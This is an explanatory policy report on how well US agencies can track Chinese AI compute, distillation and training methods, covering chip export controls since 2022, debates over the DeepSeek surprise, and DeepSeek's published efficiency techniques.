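# How Well US Agencies Can See Chinese AI Training Methods, Distillation and Computing Power

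## What US agencies need to know and who collects it

The United States restricts the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The policy rests on beliefs about how much computing power Chinese companies have, how well they use it, and how much they gain by training their models on the answers of American models. Visibility here means the ability to learn these things in time to act and with a known margin of error. US agencies keep much of what they know secret, so outsiders have to judge the agencies' visibility from regulations, published assessments, test results, court cases and occasional leaks.

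Officials concentrate on chips because computing power, or "compute", is one of the few inputs to AI that they can withhold from China. China has plenty of data, factories and engineers, but American companies, mainly Nvidia, accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Beyond Chips*, a July 2026 analysis by the American Action Forum, a think tank.

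### Basic terms

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a model of the standard design, it is commonly approximated as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An outsider can also estimate training compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, 2,000 H100s would perform 6 × 10²⁴ operations in about 87 days. A large mismatch between the two estimates suggests an error in one of them.

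Training efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. If one developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a rival matched its scores with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the rival's training would be twice as efficient.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to continue general text such as web pages, books and code. Later stages, called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions, reason and act. For instance, a developer might have the model attempt thousands of mathematics problems and reinforce whatever led to correct answers. A cost figure for pre-training alone can leave out much of the total cost.

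Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a second OpenAI model. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples.

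Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. A tester in Washington can run GLM-5.2 on a local server without Z.ai's help, but the download does not include the training data or a record of the chips used to train the model.

Export controls are US rules that forbid some sales abroad and require a license for others. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. It keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations, such as the Chinese electronics company Huawei, that nobody may ship controlled goods to without a license. The rules can also cover goods made in other countries. In 2020 BIS extended them to any firm that used US technology to produce chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*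 (2025).

It is hard to tell from a finished model alone how much of its performance came from computing power, training methods or distillation. If a Chinese model catches up with an American one sooner than expected, its developer may have had more chips than Washington thought, trained more efficiently, or distilled an American model. Test scores would look much the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Better chip tracking, for example, does nothing about a more efficient algorithm. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

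### How much knowledge is enough

Whether the agencies know enough depends on which of three jobs they want the knowledge for, since each has its own standard for what is enough.

First, officials need warning that a Chinese developer is about to make a jump in capability, while they still have time to prepare. Early signs include research papers, recruitment, large chip orders and a new data center drawing power. A rough signal four months ahead is more useful than an exact account a month afterwards. The signal also has to reach someone who will use it. Oliver Guest, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote in a comment for the institute that many policymakers seemed to be caught off guard by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although some open sources had pointed to its significance months earlier. Unreleased models are even harder to track. Carlos Perez of the security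 firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models it has not made public, which leaves "limited visibility into their true capabilities".

Enforcement needs different evidence, about named firms and particular shipments. BIS has to establish which chips went where, who bought them, who owns the buyer and who uses them now. National totals are of little help, because an official might be certain that smugglers had moved 100,000 chips into China and still lack the evidence to add any company to the Entity List. Liability also often depends on what the seller knew, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this "knowledge" standard limits firms' responsibility for the end use of their exports.

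Agencies may not act on the evidence they have. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* reports that in November 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell demanded that the Commerce Secretary explain why his department had not acted on a classified warning it received in May about the company Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that several agencies wanted Megaspeed on a list of suspected smugglers. If Cantwell's account is right, the Commerce Department had the information but failed to act on it.

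Evaluating the controls requires measuring their effect, which is the difference between what Chinese developers have achieved under the controls and what they would have achieved without them. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so an analyst has to estimate it, for example from the trend before they began. The American Action Forum argues that policymakers should expect controls to slow China's progress, not stop it, and a slowdown can only be measured against such an estimate. The margin of error matters most here, because an estimated delay of four months, give or take six, would leave open whether the controls had any effect.

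The same evidence can meet one standard and fail another. A laboratory test of a released Chinese model comes too late to provide warning and does not identify smugglers, but it provides one of the numbers needed for evaluation. A seized crate of servers can support a prosecution but reveals almost nothing about how many others got through.

### Who watches what

No single agency covers all of this. BIS sees license applications and what exporters report. It also carries out end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries to confirm that an item is in the place and with the user the exporter named. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China.

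The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of the Commerce Department. When the department set it up in June 2025, its assignments included unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, and assessments of US and adversary systems and of "the state of international AI competition". On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now uses the new name and lists much the same duties, though the center's assessment of GLM-5.2 still carries the old name.

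The intelligence community, the group of agencies that the Director of National Intelligence coordinates, handles secret collection. The CIA recruits human sources abroad, who might report on a company's plans or its chip purchases. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research analyzes what other agencies collect and what diplomats report. The Energy Department also has an intelligence office, but its particular strength is its national laboratories, which run some of the world's largest supercomputers and so employ people who can judge what a cluster of a given size could train.

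The FBI investigates espionage, theft of trade secrets and, together with BIS, illegal exports. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, so it would be more likely to find an intrusion by Chinese hackers than evidence of how a Chinese company trains its models.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) sets policy direction but does not run spies or inspectors. Private companies hold much of the raw evidence. Chip makers have sales records, cloud companies know who their customers are, and AI developers have the logs that might reveal distillation.

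### What the White House has asked for, and what the agencies have published

The fullest public list of what these bodies should find out is probably the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. OSTP led the drafting and oversees the plan, according to a House Science Committee hearing charter (2026). AGORA's archive copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), includes a recommendation to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" with possible national security implications. (A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time.) The plan assigns this work to the intelligence community, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and OSTP. This warning task has no deadline and is loosely worded, since "projects" could cover anything from a training method to a military program.

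The plan's instructions on enforcement are more concrete. The Commerce Department is to lead a new effort with intelligence officials to identify countries through which chips may be diverted, then increase end-use monitoring there, especially where BIS has no export control officer. Commerce, OSTP and the National Security Council are also to explore features that let a chip confirm its location. CAISI is to assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, how widely foreign systems have spread, and whether they contain backdoors.

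None of these assignments includes an estimate of what the export controls have achieved. CAISI's comes closest, because it covers the capability lag (the number of months a Chinese model takes to match an American one), which such an estimate would need. But the lag alone is not enough, because it can shrink through distillation or better methods even while the chip controls work as intended.

The intelligence agencies' own public statement, the *Annual Threat Assessment* of the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), is less detailed. The Director of National Intelligence released it on 18 March 2026. In its short AI section, the agencies call China the "most capable competitor" to the United States and write that it aims to take over global leadership in AI by 2030. They credit China with a large pool of talent, extensive data, government funding and growing partnerships abroad, and they describe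 advanced chips as the foundation of the most advanced AI research. The section does not cover how Chinese developers train their models, distillation, or how many chips China holds.

The agencies are more specific about other threats in the same public assessment. They estimate that al-Qa'ida has between 15,000 and 28,000 members, and they project that the number of missiles threatening the US homeland will increase from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The AI section gives no such range for Chinese compute. Readers of the public version can tell how seriously the agencies take China, but they learn very little about how well the agencies can see it. The agencies may well have a compute estimate, since the foreword offers policymakers more information in a classified setting.

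### The chip controls since 2022

The facts officials need have also changed with the rules. Under the first Trump administration, the controls mostly targeted particular companies, especially Huawei. On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted whole classes of advanced chips and chip-making equipment for China. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, and the company designed substitutes, the A800 and H800, by cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Congressional Research Service notes that DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

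The Bureau of Industry and Security released a second set of rules on 17 October 2023 that covered those substitutes by using a chip's total processing performance and performance density as criteria. Nvidia responded with the slower H20. The 2023 rules also barred shipments to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but they did not expressly cover remote access, in which a Chinese company rents time on chips in another country, such as Malaysia, instead of importing them. Data centers in Southeast Asia grew to meet the demand, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

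The US both tightened and loosened its export controls in 2025. On 15 January the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into three tiers and would have limited Chinese access to cloud computing. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It also required Nvidia to obtain licenses for the H20, then in August approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.

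In January 2026, BIS began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China case by case. The H200 has about the same peak computing speed as the H100, which the 2022 rule had blocked, and more memory. By the middle of the year, the Commerce Department had cleared roughly ten Chinese companies to buy it, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But The Cipher Brief reported that none had been delivered, because Beijing was steering its companies towards domestic chips. Counting licenses would therefore have been a poor way to estimate how many H200s were in China.

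The Bureau of Industry and Security's latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), tightens export controls again. The interim final rule went on public display on 16 November 2026. An exporter now needs a license when it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

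"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's peak speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 percent of peak speed, 750 H100s would need nearly eight months for the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run described earlier. The limit applies across linked data centers as well as within one, so agencies can no longer rely on a chip's location alone. To enforce the limit, they need to know who is renting the chips, who owns that customer, and how much the customer uses elsewhere on the same network.

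The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. The rule's legal basis is less certain. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, and it had backed a bill to extend its authority to remote access, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now says the 2023 rules covered such rentals all along.

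## Three views on whether the agencies see enough

Some people who follow the subject think US agencies know too little about Chinese AI, and they point to DeepSeek, whose success in January 2025 seemed to surprise Washington. Others think officials know enough to act, because Chinese developers publish so much and secret sources add to it. A smaller group thinks officials have the evidence but misread it. Several of the people quoted below would accept parts of more than one view.

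### The case that the agencies see too little

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, published its V2 model in May 2024 and V3 in December. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump began his second term, it released R1, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, then the best-known model of that kind. Investors reacted a week later, on 27 January, when Nvidia lost a record $600 billion in market value, as the journalist Garrison Lovely recounted in *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies*.

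Officials in Washington looked no better prepared than the market. In *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, Meyer (2025) wrote for Fortune that the administration appeared not to have seen it coming. The White House said the National Security Council was reviewing what DeepSeek meant for national security. Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, asked reporters, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" Somebody had suggested to him that morning that China might be lying, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). Warner may have been hiding what he had learned in classified briefings, but he sounded as if he had not received an answer.

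Officials did have one forecast in advance, from OpenAI. Katrina Mulligan, who works on the company's ties with military and intelligence officials, described it at a conference in June 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025). Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, her team told senior officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Energy Department, that the company believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek appeared five months later, so the forecast was right about the timing. But Mulligan said OpenAI had not expected that the first laboratory to catch up "was not a U.S. lab; it was a Chinese lab". Watching Chinese laboratories was the intelligence agencies' job, and they have not said publicly that they had identified DeepSeek beforehand.

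The agencies could have found clues in public sources. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion essay written soon after R1, lists several. Chinese media had run admiring profiles of DeepSeek since 2023 that described its ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AI that performs as well as people at all kinds of tasks) and its new 1,950-square-meter office. Hangzhou offered developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year in vouchers for computing power, the largest program of its kind in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek more than once.

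Some of these clues would have looked weaker at the time than they do in hindsight. A flattering profile and a mid-sized office would fit many Chinese startups, and the vouchers pointed to a whole city. DeepSeek's publications were a stronger clue. V2 came out eight months before R1, which would have left time for a useful warning.

The same essay concedes that outsiders cannot tell how much the agencies knew. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as fall 2024, yet senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. The Biden officials' surprise counts for more, since Trump's appointees had been in office only a week when the market fell.

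Chip Usher, a former CIA officer, runs the intelligence program at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group. He told The Cipher Brief that he had no access to current reporting but, based on how markets and policymakers had reacted, would guess that the intelligence community "did not identify DeepSeek as on the threshold of a major AI breakthrough". He also recalled an earlier shock, Huawei's Mate 60 Pro smartphone, which came out during the US commerce secretary's 2023 visit to Beijing and performed much better than Americans had expected.

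Usher recommends what he calls techno-economic intelligence, which means collecting and analyzing information about foreign technology and industry, including technology with no direct military use. The essay on the "DeepSeek surprise" says the agencies still devote most of their collection and analysis to traditional threats, and it proposes a program for techno-economic intelligence. The program would expand a small office under the Director of National Intelligence into a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center, which could draw on every kind of source and help decide what to collect. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' longer-range judgments, would assess the most important technologies every year and brief Congress and the public. More BIS staff would hold security clearances, so that the people who enforce export controls could tell the collectors what information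 they need.

The essay's most important proposal may be to loosen the rules on contacting companies, since the people who best understand a new training method usually work in industry. Intelligence analysts who want to call a counterpart at an American technology firm must first get through a long approval process, because their agencies treat the call as "foreign intelligence collection".

Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, which studies innovation policy, told a House Science subcommittee in April 2025 that DeepSeek had surprised Washington even though its research was public and its reliance on American chips was known (*Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, 2025). He blamed "a lack of institutional technical capability". The government had no analysis of its own, so its first reaction relied on DeepSeek's description of its own models. Fist asked for a team that could predict what an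 unreleased model could do from research papers, code and other indirect signs, ideally including people who had worked on the largest models. He noted that the median federal scientist or engineer is over 45, while many of the people who build and test the best models are in their twenties and outside government. He suggested putting the team at NIST, perhaps within its AI Safety Institute. Two months later, the Commerce Department turned that institute into CAISI.

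Unreleased models are harder for such a team to assess because outsiders have nothing to test. Carlos Perez of TrustedSec, who complained of limited visibility into them, also told The Cipher Brief that the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". Michael Kuiken, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, said in May 2025, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," and added that Americans should always assume so (The Washington Times, 2025). That assumption may be sensible for a military planner, but Kuiken offered no evidence of a particular hidden model. American companies also have unreleased models, so a secret Chinese model would narrow the gap only if it were further ahead of China's public models than the secret American models are ahead of America's public ones.

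Surprises appear to have continued. The Korea Times reported in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) that the Beijing startup Moonshot AI surprised Silicon Valley when it released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. The same month, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*. Their complaint concerned protecting American secrets rather than learning Chinese ones, but agencies that miss a theft are also likely to misjudge what China can build with the stolen technology.

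### The case that they see enough to act

The opposing argument starts from how much Chinese developers publish. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have published technical papers and released the weights of leading models, so government testers can run the models themselves. Outsiders can verify some of the papers' claims. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, pointed out in January 2025 that anyone can check a released model's size but not the number of tokens its developer trained it on. Training compute depends on both, so an outsider who calculates it from a paper has to trust the developer's token count.

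Private firms also gather information on Chinese computing power. In June 2025 Strider, a strategic intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project published a survey of 207 Chinese AI data centers with their addresses, operating status, computing capacity and main backers, according to The Washington Times. They wrote it partly for businesses. If a company can sell such a survey, the agencies presumably have at least as much information, although a list of data centers does not show which models run in them.

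Officials have also become more willing to describe publicly what they know. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and CISA issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The accusations over Kimi K3 concern one named company and one named model. Current and former officials from the United States, Europe and Asia also gave reporters an unusually detailed description of the role in chip acquisition of China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main spy agency. Buckley and Barnes (November 2026, *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*) report that the minister, Chen Yixin, set up a team that answers to him and helps Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips.

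The officials described a secret team inside a spy agency, so they must have had good sources, and they would not have told reporters everything. But they also said the campaign had been running for at least two years. It is not clear from the account when Western agencies found out, or how many chips the team has obtained.

Lawmakers have seen more than they have published. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) ends a joint report on Chinese AI models with a classified annex, which proves that secret material exists but not that it is good. In the public findings, the committee judges that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It also reports that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

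The CIA says it is collecting more about Chinese companies. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, told a cybersecurity conference in Washington on 8 September 2026 that Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology could be legitimate targets, according to LB.ua's *NYT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times report. He reasoned that private companies increasingly hold important information about technology, and that the line between company and state is hard to draw in China. Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), a hostile commentary from Chinese state media, notes that US officials have traditionally not spoken so openly about such work.

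Ellis's remarks touch on a long-standing US policy against spying on foreign companies to give American companies a commercial advantage, which President Obama put in writing in 2014. The policy does not stop the CIA from studying a Chinese laboratory to inform the president, but it limits what the agencies can pass on to American companies. *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026) argues that the reasons for the policy no longer hold, because national security now depends heavily on technology that private companies develop. Ellis described what the CIA means to collect but gave the public no evidence of whether it has succeeded.

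Amodei has made the most detailed argument that DeepSeek should not have been a surprise. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) shared on 29 January, he wrote that V3 should have made people take notice a month earlier, and that Anthropic had. He called the model "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve".

Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of quality falls by a factor of about four each year, as developers keep finding cheaper ways to train models. The American models that people compared with V3 were up to a year older, so a new model of the same quality should have cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, and Amodei counted this as another factor of two because a weaker model costs less to train. With a factor of four for age and two for quality, V3 could have cost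 one eighth as much as its American rivals and still have been on the usual trend. This makes DeepSeek's own figure of about $6 million, which caused much of the excitement, far less surprising.

The answer depends heavily on the factor of four. In 2020 Amodei's team had estimated yearly progress at 1.68 times. With that number, the same calculation gives only about 3.4, and an eightfold saving would be well ahead of the trend. Amodei preferred the higher number because the older estimate left out better hardware and some gains in efficiency, and because he thought progress had sped up since. He also had a stake in the answer, since he headed a competitor and advocated tighter chip controls, which DeepSeek's success seemed to discredit.

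R1 needed a separate explanation because it added a second stage of training, in which a model learns to reason through trial and error. That stage was new, and developers were spending little on it. Amodei wrote that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for very large gains, so for a while any company with a strong base model could produce a reasoning model. An analyst who understood this could have predicted something like R1 once V3 was out.

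A former OpenAI employee made much the same point to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology, saying that R1 was no great surprise to someone who already knew how o1 worked. Many people outside OpenAI had assumed that o1 depended on an elaborate search technique. The employee had spent months telling them that it was basically reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers.

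So the people who saw R1 coming knew American methods from the inside. Most government analysts lacked that knowledge, which supports the argument for easier contact between the agencies and the companies. Amodei and Mulligan also agree on what was new. Amodei wrote that the fall in cost was expected, but that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate it, which had not happened before. Mulligan said that OpenAI had foreseen the timing but not the country. If there was a failure of warning, it was mostly a failure to foresee who would catch up.

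Amodei wrote that it was impossible to determine everything about the models from outside, and he corrected a mistake of his own. In interviews he had said that DeepSeek owned 50,000 H100 chips, but the reports he relied on described a mixture of H100s and two weaker kinds of chip. The difference hardly changes a judgment about DeepSeek's overall strength, but it matters a great deal to an investigator, because Nvidia could legally sell some of those chips to China and not others.

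People who think the agencies know enough can also point to cases in which people had the knowledge they needed but did not act on it. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and years later Congress had to spend billions to remove it, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The dispute over Megaspeed may be a newer example, if the Commerce Department did have a classified warning and set it aside.

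### The case that they misread what they see

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies AI in China, argued in December 2026 that Washington reads too much into selective evidence of Chinese strength. The argument was part of a debate about whether American developers should slow down to make their models safer. Amodei had written that developers could slow by no more than their lead over China, and that democracies should therefore keep the lead as large as possible. Qian asked people on a trip to Washington, "How far ahead is far ahead?" and nobody had a clear answer.

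Qian writes that test results over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones, yet people keep describing China as catching up or about to win. Qian thinks many people are still reacting to the shock of DeepSeek and suspect that tests miss something, or that China has a hidden advantage that will soon show. Qian attributes these beliefs to "mistaking ambitions as achievements, resources as useful capabilities, and examples as the whole landscape".

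Qian gives electricity as one example. China generates about twice as much as the United States, which people cite as a reason it will win. But industry uses almost two thirds of China's power, and no amount of power will train a model without advanced chips, which China lacks. Qian adds that China has less electricity per person. This point is weaker, because a data center needs spare capacity on the grid it connects to, regardless of the national average per person.

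On data, Qian argues that American and Chinese laboratories pre-train on largely the same, mostly Western, internet, because Chinese accounts for only about 1.1 percent of text on the web and large Chinese platforms block outside collectors. China's large population and heavy surveillance therefore give its developers less of an advantage in training material than people often assume. Pre-training also matters less than it did. Qian cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5 percent of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 and would take 55 percent by late 2026, while the share of pre-training would fall from 67 percent to 7 percent. Post-training needs specialized material, such as expert solutions and practice tasks, and the Chinese industry that supplies it is young.

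Qian contrasts a few famous researchers who returned to China with a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. This is evidence against the claim that Chinese researchers are leaving the United States in large numbers, but it doesn't show how many able people never went there. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, also from December 2026, reports that more and more of the top researchers who studied in China are staying to work there. The study would miss them because it sampled people who had already left China.

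Qian writes about opinion in Washington generally, not about what analysts write in classified papers. The Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026 is the best public check on whether the agencies make the same mistakes, and some of its AI section fits Qian's description. The strengths it credits to China, such as talent and data, are mostly resources. The 2030 goal is an ambition, similar to one that China's cabinet, the State Council, set in 2017, and is little evidence of how far China has got. A short public summary may leave out better evidence, but what this one includes does not help readers distinguish China's resources from its results.

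Some of the misreading may suit technology companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how they have used the idea of a race with China to argue for lighter regulation and more military contracts. Samm Sacks, a China specialist then at the think tank New America, described the method to Transformer as "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Agencies that depend on these companies for expertise, as Fist and the techno-economic proposals recommend, would need some way to allow for the companies' self-interest. Amodei's essay illustrates the difficulty, since it combines useful technical analysis with an argument for a policy that would hold back his competitors.

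A single measure of which country is ahead can also mislead. Graham Webster of Stanford University, in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, suggests counting the tasks a given user can do only with an American model and those the user can do only with a Chinese one. The second group includes at least the tasks that require running a strong model on the user's own computers without the developer's permission. A hospital that cannot send records to an outside company might therefore find the Chinese model ahead, while a software firm would not.

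Estimates of China's progress also depend on when they are made. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world when it came out in July 2026, according to The Korea Times, and by mid-September new American models had pushed it down to ninth.

Officials can also underestimate China. Jennifer Ewbank, a former head of the CIA's digital innovation directorate, told The Cipher Brief after DeepSeek that many people in national security still saw China as a "smash-and-grab" operation that steals data and intellectual property, even though real innovation was happening there. Webster made a similar point in 2026 about the belief that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. If Ewbank is right, the same habits of interpretation led people to dismiss a company like DeepSeek in 2024 and then to overrate it in 2025. Fist's team of specialists might correct these errors, but more spies would not.

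Kuiken would probably answer that underestimating China is more dangerous than overestimating it. Qian replies that overestimating China also does harm, because "get ahead first" then becomes a permanent argument against slowing down for safety. Here they disagree about which risk is worse, and better intelligence would not settle that.

### Questions that evidence could answer

Much of the rest is factual. The three positions lead to different answers to the following questions.

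- Did any US agency single out DeepSeek before January 2025? A declassified assessment from the months between V2 and R1 would settle whether the agencies failed to notice the company or whether policymakers failed to listen.
- How much of a training run can an outsider reconstruct from a published paper and a released model? Other developers can test this by trying to reproduce the results, and analysts can check whether the stated costs and computing power are consistent with each other.
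- How far behind are Chinese models, and how much better are the ones that developers keep private? Tests can measure the released models. When a developer later publishes a model that it had been holding back, the dates of its training show how long the outside world was unaware of it.
- How much do Chinese models gain from distillation? Company logs can show how many answers a developer extracted. To find out what the answers were worth, someone would have to train similar models with and without them.
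- How many advanced chips can Chinese developers use, including rented ones abroad? If estimates from sales records, customs data and data centers agree closely, the agencies probably see this well. Wide disagreement would support those who think they see too little.
- Can anyone separate the effect of export controls from everything else that holds Chinese developers back? An estimate of their progress without the controls would show it, if its margin of error were small enough.
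- When officials predict Chinese progress, in which direction are they wrong? If the agencies see too little, China should keep beating their forecasts. If Qian is right, it should more often fall short of them. Dated predictions, kept and compared with what happened, would show which.

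## What Chinese papers and released models show about training methods and cost

The technical papers of the leading Chinese laboratories describe in detail how they build their models. It is much harder to learn how many chips they used, and DeepSeek's newest report contains less about that than its 2024 report.

Most of the published methods get more out of a limited supply of chips. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told the House Select Committee on China in April that American developers also work on efficiency, but it is much more central to Chinese research, largely because Chinese laboratories have less computing power and money.

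### How the main techniques work

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates a token to the tokens before it, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part consists of many small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A router scores the experts for each token and picks those with the highest scores, and the model adds up their outputs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes such a model, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. A conventional model of the same size would need about 18 times as many operations per token, but it would probably also perform better, so the real saving in computation is less than 18-fold. The technique does not save memory, because the chips still have to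 hold all 671 billion parameters.

If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable number that the router uses only to choose experts. After every training step, the software lowers that number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

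Compressed attention reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. The model normally stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token so that it does not have to compute them again. This store grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, introduced with V2, stores one short vector per token and reconstructs most of the keys and values from it. This saves memory mainly when the model is running, including during the part of post-training when it may generate millions of practice answers.

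DeepSeek went further with V4, which it released on 24 April 2026, according to the model's documentation (DeepSeek, 2026). Some of V4's layers merge the stored entries of every 4 tokens into one, and others merge every 128. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that for a text of a million tokens, the larger version, V4-Pro, needs a tenth of the storage of its late-2025 predecessor, V3.2.

Low-precision arithmetic saves time and memory. Developers have usually trained models with 16-bit numbers. An 8-bit number in the FP8 format takes half the space, and in theory a chip can multiply such numbers twice as fast. But the format covers a narrow range, so one unusually large value can force the software to round many smaller ones almost to zero. DeepSeek divided the numbers into small groups and gave each group its own scale, so that an outlier affects only its own group. It also found that the H800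 chip lost accuracy when adding up many 8-bit products, with an error of nearly 2 percent at worst in one test. Its software therefore moved the running total to more precise circuits at regular intervals.

DeepSeek tested this on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from training with 16-bit numbers.

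Some developers have since gone down to 4 bits, which allow only 16 values. Moonshot built its Kimi K2 Thinking model to run on 4-bit integers (INT4), which makes it much cheaper to operate, as Chan explained to the committee. For V4, DeepSeek stored the experts' parameters in a 4-bit floating-point format, FP4. During post-training, the software repeatedly rounded these parameters to 4 bits so the model adapted to the rounding. DeepSeek notes that today's chips run this mixture of formats no faster than plain FP8, so the benefit for now is memory. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would fill 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits each, compared with 0.8 terabytes at 4 bits.

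Chips can train a model faster if they exchange data while they compute. When a developer spreads the experts over many chips, the chips constantly have to send each other data. DeepSeek's paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that this was a particular problem on the H800, because Nvidia had cut its link speed from the H100's 900 gigabytes per second to 400 to comply with US rules. In V3's training, communication took about as long as computation, so a chip that did them in turn would have spent about half its time waiting. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe that feeds batches of text in from both ends of the chain of chips, so that each chip can compute on one batch while it transfers data for another. The engineers also limited each token to four machines and set aside 20 of each chip's processing units to handle the traffic.

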